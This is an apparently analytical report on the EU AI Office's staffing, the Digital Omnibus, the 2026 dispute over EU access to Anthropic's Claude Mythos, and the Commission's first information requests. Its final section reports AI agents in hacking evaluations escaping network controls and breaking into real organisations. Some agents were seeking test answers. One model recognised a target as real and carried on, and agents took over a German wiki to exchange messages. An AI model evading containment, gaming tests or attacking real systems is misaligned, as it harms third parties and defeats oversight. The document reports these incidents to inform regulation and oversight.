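Pay was the most obvious obstacle to hiring in 2025. The Office advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, on which EU staff pay little tax, while technical staff at the leading AI companies could easily earn over $1 million, according to Transformer. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the Act, thought the Office's salaries were good for almost any other sector but uncompetitive in AI. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, said that rigid pay scales left the Commission little room to offer more.

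Recruitment also took several months, and Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute said that some candidates had accepted other jobs while they waited. The Commission hires only EU citizens, which rules out most of the people who work on frontier models in California and London. Siddhi Pal of Interface, a European think tank, called the pool of European AI experts very small. She said that many had moved to the United States for higher pay and that others preferred cities such as London, Paris or Amsterdam to Brussels.

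The Office was also under pressure to balance its staff among the 27 nationalities. Baneth doubted that any formal rule required this and thought it was more likely an unspoken political wish. This pressure comes from being supranational, because each government wants its own citizens in the institution, whereas any public body may struggle to match private salaries. A body with more member states would probably face stronger pressure, although it would also have more people to choose from.

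The Office did attract some strong candidates. It recruited 27 technology specialists in two hiring rounds, in March and July 2024. The AI Safety unit's first member was Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and RAND, and others came from Google and the UK's AI Security Institute. But at least two members of the Office moved to the UK institute in 2025.

The search for a lead scientific adviser took longest. Applications closed in December 2024, but the post was still empty in autumn 2025, as was the post of head of the AI Safety unit. On 3 August 2026, the day after its enforcement powers began, the Commission announced that it had appointed Alessandro Abate, a professor of computer science at Oxford, as lead scientific adviser (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). By then the experts had finished the code, and the year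 of informal dialogue with providers was over.

The notice for the 2027 posts keeps most of the old obstacles. Applicants must be EU citizens, know two official EU languages, register in the EU's general recruitment database and fill in a separate form. When a post becomes vacant, the Commission picks the closest matches from its list of applicants, who may have to take a computer-based test as well as an interview. Successful candidates get a one-year contract, which the Commission can extend to a maximum of six years.

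An experienced engineer may hesitate to leave a permanent job for a one-year contract. The six-year limit also means the Office will lose people who have learned how the companies work. The notice covers a wide range of technical skills, from protecting model weights to assessing biological risks. But it also includes roles for lawyers, paralegals and operations staff, so only some of the roughly 40 recruits would test models.

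### The UK's AI Security Institute

The UK has hired much faster. Its AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, had over 150 staff in December 2024, by Voss's count. In August 2025 it had about 250, about 90 of them technical, according to Transformer. According to the 2025–26 annual report of DSIT, the government department responsible for the institute, it has over 100 technical staff and has tested more than 30 advanced models.

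The AI Safety unit is the closest equivalent in Brussels to the UK institute. It had 38 members in July 2026, and even if all of them counted as technical staff, the institute would still have had more than two and a half times as many. Comparing the institute's 250 staff with the Office's 145 is less useful, because much of the Office promotes AI or supports research, while the institute concentrates on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI.

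The institute also started with more money, £100 million against the Office's €46.5 million, according to figures from the Center for Future Generations that Transformer cites. The institute's funding was about two and a half times as large at the exchange rates of the time. These figures cover initial funding, not current spending.

The UK government gave the institute more freedom than an ordinary department. Ian Hogarth, its chair, compared it to a start-up within government. The institute can pay more than usual civil-service rates and accepts nearly all nationalities for many technical jobs. Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American, leads its red team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that he chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco. He could not have applied for a similar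 post in the AI Office without EU citizenship.

Well-known researchers may also attract other researchers. The AI Security Institute's chief scientist and research director have led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and its chief technology officer led OpenAI's governance team. The equivalent scientific post at the AI Office was vacant for much of the period when the Office most needed to recruit.

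Uuk found it hard to understand why the Office was so much less ambitious than the UK institute, which has no comparable law to enforce. The lack of a law may help the institute recruit, because its researchers can spend the week trying to break a model, while those in Brussels may have to spend part of it preparing a case file that will stand up in court. However, the institute relies on agreements with developers for access to their models and cannot fine a company that refuses access.

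### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In November 2025, while still looking for staff, the Commission proposed adding to the Office's work. Its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) would amend the AI Act to, among other things, concentrate the supervision of many AI systems in the Office. Parliament and the Council had agreed on a text by 20 May 2026, when the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #102* (2026) reported that the text strengthened the Office's powers.

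The Omnibus delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems. The rules for stand-alone systems, such as software that scores exams, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The rules for systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. In its proposal, the Commission had blamed the need for a delay on missing technical standards and the slow appointment of national authorities. The August 2026 date for general-purpose models did not change. The amendments also banned, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content without a person's consent, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*.

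The Omnibus gave the Office exclusive responsibility for AI systems, such as ChatGPT, that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The original Act had already let the Office supervise these systems, but not exclusively. The Omnibus also gave it exclusive responsibility for AI systems integrated into very large online platforms and search engines, which the Digital Services Act defines as those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. If a company other than OpenAI builds a recruitment tool on an OpenAI model, a national authority still supervises the tool, unless it forms part of a very large platform.

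The Commission wanted exclusive powers over these systems. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* reported that the member states accepted the transfer but added restrictions during the negotiations. They evidently still had reservations about moving power to the Commission, two years after giving it sole control over the models.

A single authority avoids conflicting decisions about the same product. The Commission also argued that member states were struggling to find specialised staff. Kai Zenner, a European Parliament adviser who helped to draft the Act, had similarly warned in 2025 that most member states were "almost broke" and were losing experts to technology companies that paid better, according to Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. This shortage became a reason to move work to the Office, although the Office was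 also short of experts. The move can still make sense, because one team of specialists is easier to assemble than 27.

#### The 53 posts

The Commission estimated that the new tasks would take 53 full-time posts, of which 15 would be filled by moving people within the Office and 38 would be new. The work includes checking documents, datasets and sometimes source code, supervising tests in real conditions, and handling complaints and serious incidents. Under the proposal, the Office would also assess some high-risk systems before they go on sale and, from 2028, run a "sandbox" in which companies can develop and test new systems under supervision.

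These are the 38 posts that the press reported in July 2026. The Commission justified them by citing the new work on AI systems rather than the supervision of general-purpose models. It stated in its proposal that current staff levels were "only sufficient for the current scope of supervision" and that existing staff were already fully occupied.

On these figures, the Office would grow from 145 people to 183, but 53 of them would work on the new tasks. That would leave 130 for everything else, 15 fewer than before. The Omnibus could therefore reduce the attention that frontier models get.

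This calculation is probably too pessimistic. An official who has evaluated a model will understand the chatbot built on it, and the proposal relied on this overlap. The high-risk rules have also been delayed, so the most demanding part of the new work will not begin until December 2027.

The timing of the recruitment is more worrying. The Commission budgeted for six months of the additional staff in 2026 but scheduled the recruitment for 2027 in its notice. It still began enforcing the transparency rules and the bans on certain AI practices for these systems on 2 August 2026, so the existing staff have had to do the additional work for at least several months.

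### Help from outside the Office

The Commission makes up for part of the shortage with contracts. In 2025 it announced a tender worth €9.08 million for technical help with AI safety and divided it into six lots. Five of them each cover one kind of risk:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm;
- cyber offence;
- loss of control;
- harmful manipulation;
- "sociotechnical" risks, which arise from the way AI and society affect each other.

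For each of these risks, the contractors hold workshops to work out how the harm could occur, build tests, write a standard assessment procedure and monitor how the risk develops. The sixth lot pays for software that the Office can use to run many different tests on general-purpose AI, including AI agents.

FAR.AI, a research organisation in California, leads the group that won the first lot. It will supply threat models, tests and assessments of frontier models, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. SecureBio, an American non-profit that works on preventing pandemics, will develop the biological tests (SecureBio, 2026). Its partners include the French organisation SaferAI and the British research group GovAI. Technopolis Group, a European consultancy, is working on the fifth lot (*AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office*, 2026).

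Contracts let the Office use experts it could not employ. SecureBio already had a contract with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation for similar tests, but its American staff could not become Commission officials. The €9.08 million is also substantial for an office of this size. The Commission's estimates for the Omnibus work out at roughly €100,000 a year for each temporary post, so the money would pay for about 90 years of one person's work.

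The Office still needs people who can tell a good test from a bad one, and much of the contractors' expertise may leave when their contracts end. Because the field is small, contractors can also have conflicting roles. SaferAI, for example, works for the Office and has joined other organisations in publicly urging the Commission to enforce the Act vigorously. Developers could use this to question the Office's impartiality in a contested case, even though it does not make SaferAI's technical work unreliable.

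The Office can also call on the Scientific Panel's 60 experts, but they first met only shortly before the Commission's powers began. They also have to help national authorities that ask, as Marcelin notes, so they can't give all their time to the Office. For cybersecurity, the Office can turn to the EU agency ENISA and to another unit of its own department, according to Agence Europe.

### How many people would be enough

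In December 2024, Voss called for more than 200 people in the two enforcement units by the end of 2025. He described the Office as "massively understaffed", pointing out that interested parties had waited months for a template for the public summary of training data, and that the Commission had begun consulting on banned uses of AI only three months before the bans applied. In August 2026 the two units had 71 people, little more than a third of the number he had called for.

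Voss based the figure of 200 on the team that enforces the Digital Services Act. Virkkunen had promised that this team would reach 200 staff by the end of 2025, and Voss wanted the same ambition for AI. The comparison shows what the Commission can do when it makes a law a priority, but not how much work the AI Act creates. A team that supervises a few model developers may need fewer people than one responsible for the EU's largest online platforms and search engines.

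Pour Demain, a think tank, later recommended a smaller number and allowed more time to reach it. According to Christoph, it found the Office's projected staff and budget inadequate for the enforcement work ahead and called for at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. That is more than twice the size of the two enforcement units combined and more than four times the size of the AI Safety unit. The Office's total of 145 is not a fair comparison because it includes people who fund research or promote AI.

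Christoph also considers the Office badly under-resourced. He writes that the team that began enforcing the Digital Services Act in 2023 was larger and had years of experience in competition law. He thinks the tasks from the Omnibus worsen the problem.

#### What legal powers can replace

Legal powers can make up for a small staff when the Office is gathering information. In March 2026, before the Commission could impose fines, an official complained that larger providers were hesitant to share information, including the mandatory summary of their training data. Some smaller companies had been more forthcoming, according to *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, 2026). A larger staff might have sent more reminders, but it could not have compelled companies to answer. Since August, the Commission has been able to fine companies that don't.

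The Act also leaves most testing and documentation to developers, and the Commission can bring in outside experts when it evaluates a model itself. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, who counted only about 35 people working on enforcement, told Soares that the Office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. That seems sensible, although it would leave smaller providers with little supervision.

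The Office's powers are less able to make up for a shortage of staff when it has to judge what it receives. A company can answer a request with thousands of pages, and officials have to notice what is missing. Outside experts can run a test, but officials have to decide what to test, check that the experts are independent and determine whether the result shows an infringement. If the company challenges that decision in court, the Commission has to defend it against well-paid lawyers.

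If each contested case needed a team of ten, three cases at once would occupy 30 of the 71 people in the enforcement units, or more than 40 percent, not counting routine work such as reading other companies' reports. The Office might then avoid opening a fourth case or accept weak promises in order to close an existing one. Developers can do the same calculation, so a staff shortage can weaken the threat of a fine even if the law allows a very large one.

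Informal supervision also requires skilled staff. The European Commission prefers to start with technical compliance dialogues, and an official who cannot follow the technical argument in them has little choice but to accept the company's account.

With 71 people, the Commission can probably follow a handful of developers closely if they cooperate. It would struggle if several challenged its decisions at once, or if the number of systemic-risk models rose into the hundreds, as the code's drafters warned it could.

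## The 2026 dispute over access to Claude Mythos

In spring 2026 the Commission wanted access to Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic was sharing with only a few organisations. Anthropic had signed the whole Code of Practice, and its duties under the AI Act had applied for eight months, but the Commission could not yet enforce them. An EU agency got permission to use the model only in September.

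### Why Anthropic held the model back

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it.

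The same ability helps a defender repair a flaw and an attacker break in through it. Anthropic said it did not yet have safeguards good enough to block the model's most dangerous answers, so it did not release the model to the public. It gave access to 11 launch partners, all American, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. They were meant to fix their systems before attackers had similar tools. These reasons explain the group's small size but not why it was mainly American.

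The restricted release was consistent with the Code of Practice, which includes release to vetted users among its safety measures. GGI Global Alliance's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* (2026) presents it as an example of developers adapting their releases to reduce systemic risk. The Commission's problem was that Anthropic's vetted users did not include an EU body.

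### The Commission's requests in April and May

The Commission first pointed to the code. In April its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said that signatories had to assess and reduce the risks of a service whether or not they offered it in Europe, according to GMT8 Press. His statement concerned Anthropic's duties and gave the Commission no right to see the model.

At a committee debate on 6 May, members of the European Parliament argued that EU rules were insufficient for models such as Mythos and called on the Commission to act urgently, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*. Anthropic had declined an invitation to discuss the model with them and with ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because of the short notice.

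On 11 May Regnier said the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic but still had no access. OpenAI had meanwhile offered its own cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to the AI Office and to European governments and businesses. George Osborne, the former British finance minister who led the talks for OpenAI, said the aim was to make sure European institutions and utilities had proper defences, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

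OpenAI's offer showed that an American developer could share a model with advanced hacking abilities with the EU. However, *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026) reported that the White House opposed wider access to Mythos on security grounds, so Anthropic may not have been solely responsible for the delay. Harry Law, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, suggested to Schaefer that Anthropic may also have wanted only the best outside testers, with little risk of leaks or bureaucratic delay, and that the AI Office was "an unknown quantity". If he was right, slow hiring also made it harder for the Office to win a developer's trust.

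### The offer to ENISA and the American export order

In late May, Commission officials travelled to San Francisco to learn more about Mythos and to ask Anthropic to make it available to the EU, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). That weekend Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, the company's programme for vetted users. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA would be the first EU agency with access.

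On 2 June Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) made access conditional on meeting the company's security requirements and described several weeks of close collaboration with partners, the security industry and the US government.

Before ENISA could start, the EU had to set up a secure way to use the model, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. The two sides also had to agree on how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems, as heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos* reported, citing the Financial Times. This concern was reasonable because Anthropic by default keeps data from the use of Mythos models for 30 days to monitor safety. If an agency used one to search European systems for flaws, a foreign company could be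 left with a record of unrepaired weaknesses.

On 9 June, while these talks continued, Anthropic released two products that used the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5 was for a small group of Glasswing partners and had fewer.

Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either product, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both products for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in the use of export controls on frontier AI in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

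The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that other public models could find the same flaws. It accepted that a government should be able to block an unsafe release, but said this should happen through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

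The Commission responded that the controls should not discriminate and began to assess their effects on EU users, according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). It could do little else because the AI Act gives it no authority over an American export order. Regnier had said when Anthropic made its offer that the Commission was intensifying talks on powerful models with partners including the United States, according to Pisonero Hernández's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*.

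Some organisations that already had the older Mythos Preview kept it, including the American companies Dragos and Cisco. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) described ENISA as cut off, but an ENISA official had said earlier that the agency did not yet have active access. The US order therefore probably stopped ENISA from starting rather than interrupted its work.

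The US government eased its controls in stages. On 26 June it approved the return of Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations, which Fortune (2026) put at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. On 30 June it lifted the controls altogether, and the next day Anthropic made Fable 5 available again worldwide. But *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) says the company was still coordinating with the government on access to Mythos 5 for other partners, at home and abroad. The government therefore kept some influence over which foreigners could use the model after its formal order had ended.

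On 1 July the Commission confirmed that Anthropic's invitation to ENISA had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). At a hearing on 14 July, members of Parliament questioned Anthropic about Europe's dependence on American AI, according to IAPP's *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty*. They had asked for its head of public policy, but Anthropic sent a technical employee who had joined in April, as SC Media's *European lawmakers criticize Anthropic for AI policy hearing representation* reported.

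### What ENISA received in September

On 10 September the Commission announced that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 and was testing it. This was about 100 days after Anthropic made its offer and five months after Anthropic announced the Preview. The US order had been in force for only 18 of those 100 days, so it cannot explain the whole delay. The rest came from some mixture of the talks over terms, the EU's security preparations and Anthropic's coordination with Washington, but public reports do not show how much each contributed.

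ENISA's access is also limited to defensive use, and the agency did not receive the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. Newman (2026) reported in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* that ENISA already had two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6 Astra.

An agency with an older version may miss software flaws that an attacker with a newer model would find. On Anthropic's test of whether a model can rediscover known flaws, Mythos 5.1 scored 78.3 percent and its successor 89.6 percent, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. In October Anthropic said it would move Glasswing members to a new programme that includes Mythos 5.1 and future models. ENISA should benefit if it counts as a member, but neither side has confirmed this publicly.

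The Commission and ENISA are preparing a blueprint for European access to advanced models. They are building a secure testing platform with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, and plan to have it ready by the end of 2026. The platform could shorten the next negotiation because the EU would already have a safe place to run a model, but the developer would still have to agree to put its model there.

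### Defensive use and inspection by a regulator

The EU had two different reasons to want access to Mythos, which much of the coverage did not distinguish. A cybersecurity agency uses a model to find and repair flaws in other software, while a regulator examines the model itself to learn what it can do, how well its safeguards work and whether its provider obeys the law.

| | Defensive use | Inspection by the regulator |
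|---|---|---|
| Suitable EU body | ENISA | The AI Office |
| What it needs | A working model and a secure place to use it | Test results, and access deep enough to check them |
| Power to compel access before 2 August 2026 | None | None |
| Power to compel access since then | None | Article 92, for models that the AI Act covers |
| Outcome for Mythos by early December 2026 | ENISA has used Mythos 5 since September | The Commission has not announced an evaluation |

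The Commission's requests mixed oversight with defence. Its officials went to San Francisco to seek information about the model's abilities, which a regulator needs, and to obtain the model for the EU, which would help European defenders. Regnier spoke of getting "a clear picture on the potential risks". Anthropic, however, offered to let ENISA join a programme for defenders.

ENISA has no power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Its experience with Mythos could help the AI Office, but it is unclear whether ENISA could pass on test results for an investigation, since it may use the model only for defence. The September agreement made Europe somewhat better at defending itself but did not clearly improve its supervision of Anthropic.

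*Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, conflates access to inspect a model with access to use it. It argues that the AI Office should be able to evaluate hacking abilities itself rather than rely on developers' reports. It supports this by citing ENISA's wait for Mythos, and describes the EU as "queuing" for access. The recommendation is sensible, but ENISA's wait is better evidence of Europe's dependence on American tools than of a failure to inspect models.

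The UK's AI Security Institute had the kind of access a regulator needs, though it is not a regulator. According to CEPS, it tested Mythos Preview and found that the model completed expert-level cybersecurity tasks more than 70 percent of the time. It also helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before release. This access also depended on Anthropic's consent, and an insider told Techzine that the institute had not received Mythos 5.1 either. Its good reputation and long relationship with the company probably explain its earlier access.

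### Whether the AI Act covered Mythos

The Commission's powers over Anthropic extend only to models the company offers in the EU. It is unclear whether Anthropic offered Mythos there, and the answer may differ between versions.

It is doubtful whether the Act applied to Mythos Preview. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026), the model was available only from data centres in Virginia and only to organisations on an approved list. The data centres' location does not settle the question, because a European customer can use a server in Virginia. The small number of users may not settle it either, since the Act's definition of "placing on the market" sets no minimum. The Commission could argue that the Act applied if Anthropic supplied the Preview commercially to even one company in the EU, but it would have a weak case if Anthropic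 supplied nobody there.

Anthropic might also rely on the Act's exclusion for research and testing, but the name "research preview" would help its case only a little. The preview looks more like a commercial service than an experiment, because Glasswing partners used the model to secure real software and Anthropic had set a price for use after their free credits ran out.

The Commission has a much stronger case for Mythos 5. Anthropic offers Fable 5 to the public worldwide, including in Europe, and says that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model. The Act regulates models separately from the products built on them. Some of Fable 5's safeguards are classifiers, separate AI systems that block dangerous requests and answers, so they are not part of the model. Since 2 August, the Commission has therefore been able to argue that it may inspect the model behind Mythos 5 because Anthropic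 already sells that model in Europe as Fable 5.

Anthropic could respond that some of Fable's safeguards come from training, which would make the two versions slightly different models. This might not help Anthropic much, because the Commission could evaluate Fable 5 and ask for access without the safeguards. The Commission's testers can have the same access as the provider's employees.

The Act has a gap for models that a developer keeps to itself or offers only outside Europe. An attacker who stole such a model could still use it against a hospital in Lyon from anywhere in the world. Regnier's statement in April suggests that the Commission expects signatories to deal with these risks too, but the code requires a Model Report only for models about to go on the EU market.

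### Whether binding powers would have changed the outcome

From April to September, an authority that acts for 27 countries depended on Anthropic's consent, and for part of that time also on a decision by the US government. Neither the size of the European market nor Anthropic's signature on the code removed this dependence.

Defenders of the EU's arrangement can fairly reply that the Commission did not have its binding powers until 2 August. Before then it could only ask for access, and Anthropic broke no access order by declining, so the dispute is poor evidence that the powers do not work. ENISA got its access less than six weeks after the powers took effect, so they may have strengthened the Commission's position. However, the talks were already under way and the US had lifted its controls a month earlier, so the timing is only weak evidence that the powers helped.

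The reply is weaker when access is sought for defensive use. Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model, but not order its developer to supply it as a tool for finding flaws in European power grids. Even if every power in the Act had been available in April, ENISA would have needed Anthropic's agreement to use Mythos for this purpose.

The powers would not have overridden the American order either. If the US government repeated its June order and the Commission then demanded access to the same model for an evaluation, Anthropic could not obey both governments, because nearly all the Commission's testers would be foreign nationals under the order. The Commission could threaten a fine, but breaking US export-control law can lead to criminal penalties. Anthropic would probably obey Washington and argue in the EU's courts that it had no choice.

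Threatening to remove a model from the European market would not help the Commission either, because the American order would already have removed it. The Commission would have more influence over the models that Anthropic could still sell in Europe, but it could not lawfully punish the company by banning a model that complied with the Act.

The US government is getting access earlier. When the export controls ended, Anthropic promised designated US government partners expanded pre-release access to models that substantially advance abilities relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power to support their tests. These promises are voluntary, like Anthropic's agreement with ENISA, but they apply before a model reaches the public. ENISA received Mythos 5 three months after the first partners did.

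The Commission has not publicly tried to use Article 92 to examine Mythos, so nobody knows how Anthropic would respond to a formal order. Euronews reported in October that the first test of the new powers instead concerned safety incidents at AI labs (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026).

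## The first information requests and the AI agents that broke out of tests

On 21 July 2026, 12 days before the Commission could enforce the rules for general-purpose models, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into another company's systems. Nine days later, Anthropic reported that its models had gained access to three organisations. The Commission first used its new powers on 24 August, when it sent information requests to developers, and it has since questioned both companies about the incidents. By 6 December it had announced no formal proceedings. Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers what a model does during a test.

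### What happened at OpenAI and Anthropic

Both companies were measuring how well their models could hack. In such a test, an AI agent has to break into a system built for the test. The developer switches off some safeguards, because the test cannot measure the hacking ability of a model that refuses to attack. The test is therefore safe only if the agent cannot reach real systems.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's agents got round the controls that cut them off from the internet and, from 11 July, broke into servers belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were searching for the answers to their test, and they obtained login details and a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and made it public on 16 July. OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July.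 OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July and disclosed its part on 21 July. In an update to its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) added that the agents had also entered four accounts on other services.

An internal research model carried out most of the intrusion, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public, repeated one of the attacks and copied some private test data into a public dataset. OpenAI first described the internal model as "pre-release", then said a week later that it had never intended to release the model. The correction matters legally because the AI Act's duties depend on whether a model reaches the market.

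One of OpenAI's teams had already seen agents reach the internet without permission in late May. On 27 June, two weeks before the breach, a monitoring tool alerted the company to suspicious activity, but the staff on call decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI opened a security investigation on 5 July, repaired the affected system and then resumed its tests. OpenAI says the people in charge of that response did not know how significant the earlier observations were.

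OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. The review began on 23 July and had found three incidents by the next day, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The earliest dated from April, and the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed anything. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which helped to run the tests, the test machines were connected to the internet, so the models did not have to break out. The models had been told that the machines were not connected.

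Anthropic considers this closer to an operational failure than to misbehaviour by the models. That is a fair account of how the incidents began, because the models had reason to treat every target as part of an exercise, but a less convincing one of what happened next. In all four runs of one test, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the target was a real company, but carried on. It gained access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another incident, Claude Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet but wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation. Only an unreleased research model stopped when it found evidence that its target was real.

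### What the companies reported to the AI Office

Under the Code of Practice, which both companies signed, the first report on a serious cybersecurity breach is due within five days of the company learning that its model was involved. If that deadline applied here, OpenAI had until 25 July and Anthropic until 29 July.

OpenAI had notified the EU of the Hugging Face breach under the AI Act by 26 August, when Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* mentioned the notification. The company also filed a report on a separate spring incident in which its agents took over a disused German wiki and exchanged messages on it. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed the second report but would not say when it arrived, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The date would show whether OpenAI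 reported without undue delay, as Article 55 requires. Regnier also said that incident reports were "not just a tick-box" and had to be precise about the measures a company planned to take.

Anthropic's public account says that it notified Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July, although it was still trying to reach one of them, and later notified the operators of a software registry that one of its models had misused. The account does not mention the AI Office. Anthropic may have reported to the Office privately, since neither the Act nor the code requires a company to announce such a report.

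OpenAI may have made it slightly harder to argue later that the Act did not apply by reporting under it. The company could reply that it reported as a precaution, and a report under the code is not an admission of wrongdoing. A company with doubts about the law still has good reason to report, because staying silent would be risky if a court later sided with the Commission.

### The requests of 24 August

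The Commission sent its first information requests 22 days after its powers began. Mätzler reports that they went to providers of general-purpose models, and that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. Two days later, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the questions to Euractiv but did not name the companies.

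The security questions covered three subjects:

- how a company protects its models and the buildings and machines that house them, so that neither people nor an AI can steal a model;
- how much access it gives to outside evaluators, and what it does with safety recommendations from outsiders;
- how it monitors the use of a model after release.

The question about outside evaluators comes from the code rather than Article 55. The Commission can use the answers to check whether signatories are keeping their commitments and to compare other companies with the signatories.

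When Virkkunen first described the three subjects, she did not explicitly mention models escaping from tests. On 9 October, she said the security questions included whether models run in environments that they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The August requests therefore seem to have addressed the summer's problem in general terms, although Virkkunen did not say that they covered particular incidents.

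#### How the Commission chose the recipients

Only some developers of the most advanced models received the security questions. Virkkunen said the Commission had already been in very close dialogue with others over the previous months. This fits the Office's stated preference for informal dialogue, saves work for a small staff, and gives companies a reason to cooperate early. But outsiders cannot check whether the companies that received no questions had given fuller answers or merely had better relations with the officials.

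The Commission sent the copyright questions to more than 30 companies, and its criteria for choosing them were clearer. They had either not published the required summary of their training data or not answered the Commission's informal questions about copyright. Euractiv reported that many summaries had been sketchy and that some companies had published none. A missing summary is easy to prove, because the Act requires the provider to make it public. The requests let an office with 71 people in its two enforcement units cover a large part of the market with little work.

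Several Chinese companies also received binding requests, Virkkunen told European news agencies in an interview reported in Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). Their replies will test how far the Commission's authority reaches, because some of these companies do little business in Europe and have less to lose from a fine there.

#### What happens if a company does not answer

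According to Euractiv, the Commission can send a second request if a company doesn't answer the first, and a company that ignores both risks a fine. The AI Act arguably allows a fine after the first request, but a second one would give the Commission a safer case in court. It would also take more time, and a company that wanted to delay could wait for the second request before preparing its answer.

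In December the Commission confirmed that it had received replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. It has not announced a fine against any company for failing to answer.

### Further questions and a possible formal investigation

The Commission does not publish its requests, and the press dates them differently, so the order of the later steps is partly uncertain.

On 9 October the Scientific Panel held a special meeting about models escaping human control, the difficulty of monitoring them and the use of AI to improve AI, according to the European Commission. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, describes the experts' warning to Virkkunen that leading developers were building ever more powerful models without adequate security and that many incidents might go unreported. Unlike a qualified alert, a special meeting has no legal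 consequence.

Virkkunen named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of the information requests in the interview that Inside IT reported on 12 October. Two days later, in a speech in Dublin, she confirmed that the Office had sent requests about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of use. The same day, Euronews connected the requests to the summer's incidents. Both companies had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the Office had found insufficient.

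In November the Commission asked both companies for more information about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and security practices in response. According to Uuk, who cites the news site Rapporteur, the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month, though the decision might slip to January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarised the report on 6 December and quoted a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Opening proceedings would mean that the Commission was considering a fine.

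It is unclear how many rounds of questions the Commission sent. The subjects that Virkkunen listed in Dublin match those of the August requests, so the requests disclosed on 14 October may have been the August ones. But Bloomberg's sources said that the Commission wrote to both companies in October to ask for details of the breaches and to find out whether any EU-based organisations were affected. Those questions closely resemble the ones reported in November. The simplest explanation is that there were two rounds, a general one in August and one about the incidents in October or November, but there may have been three.

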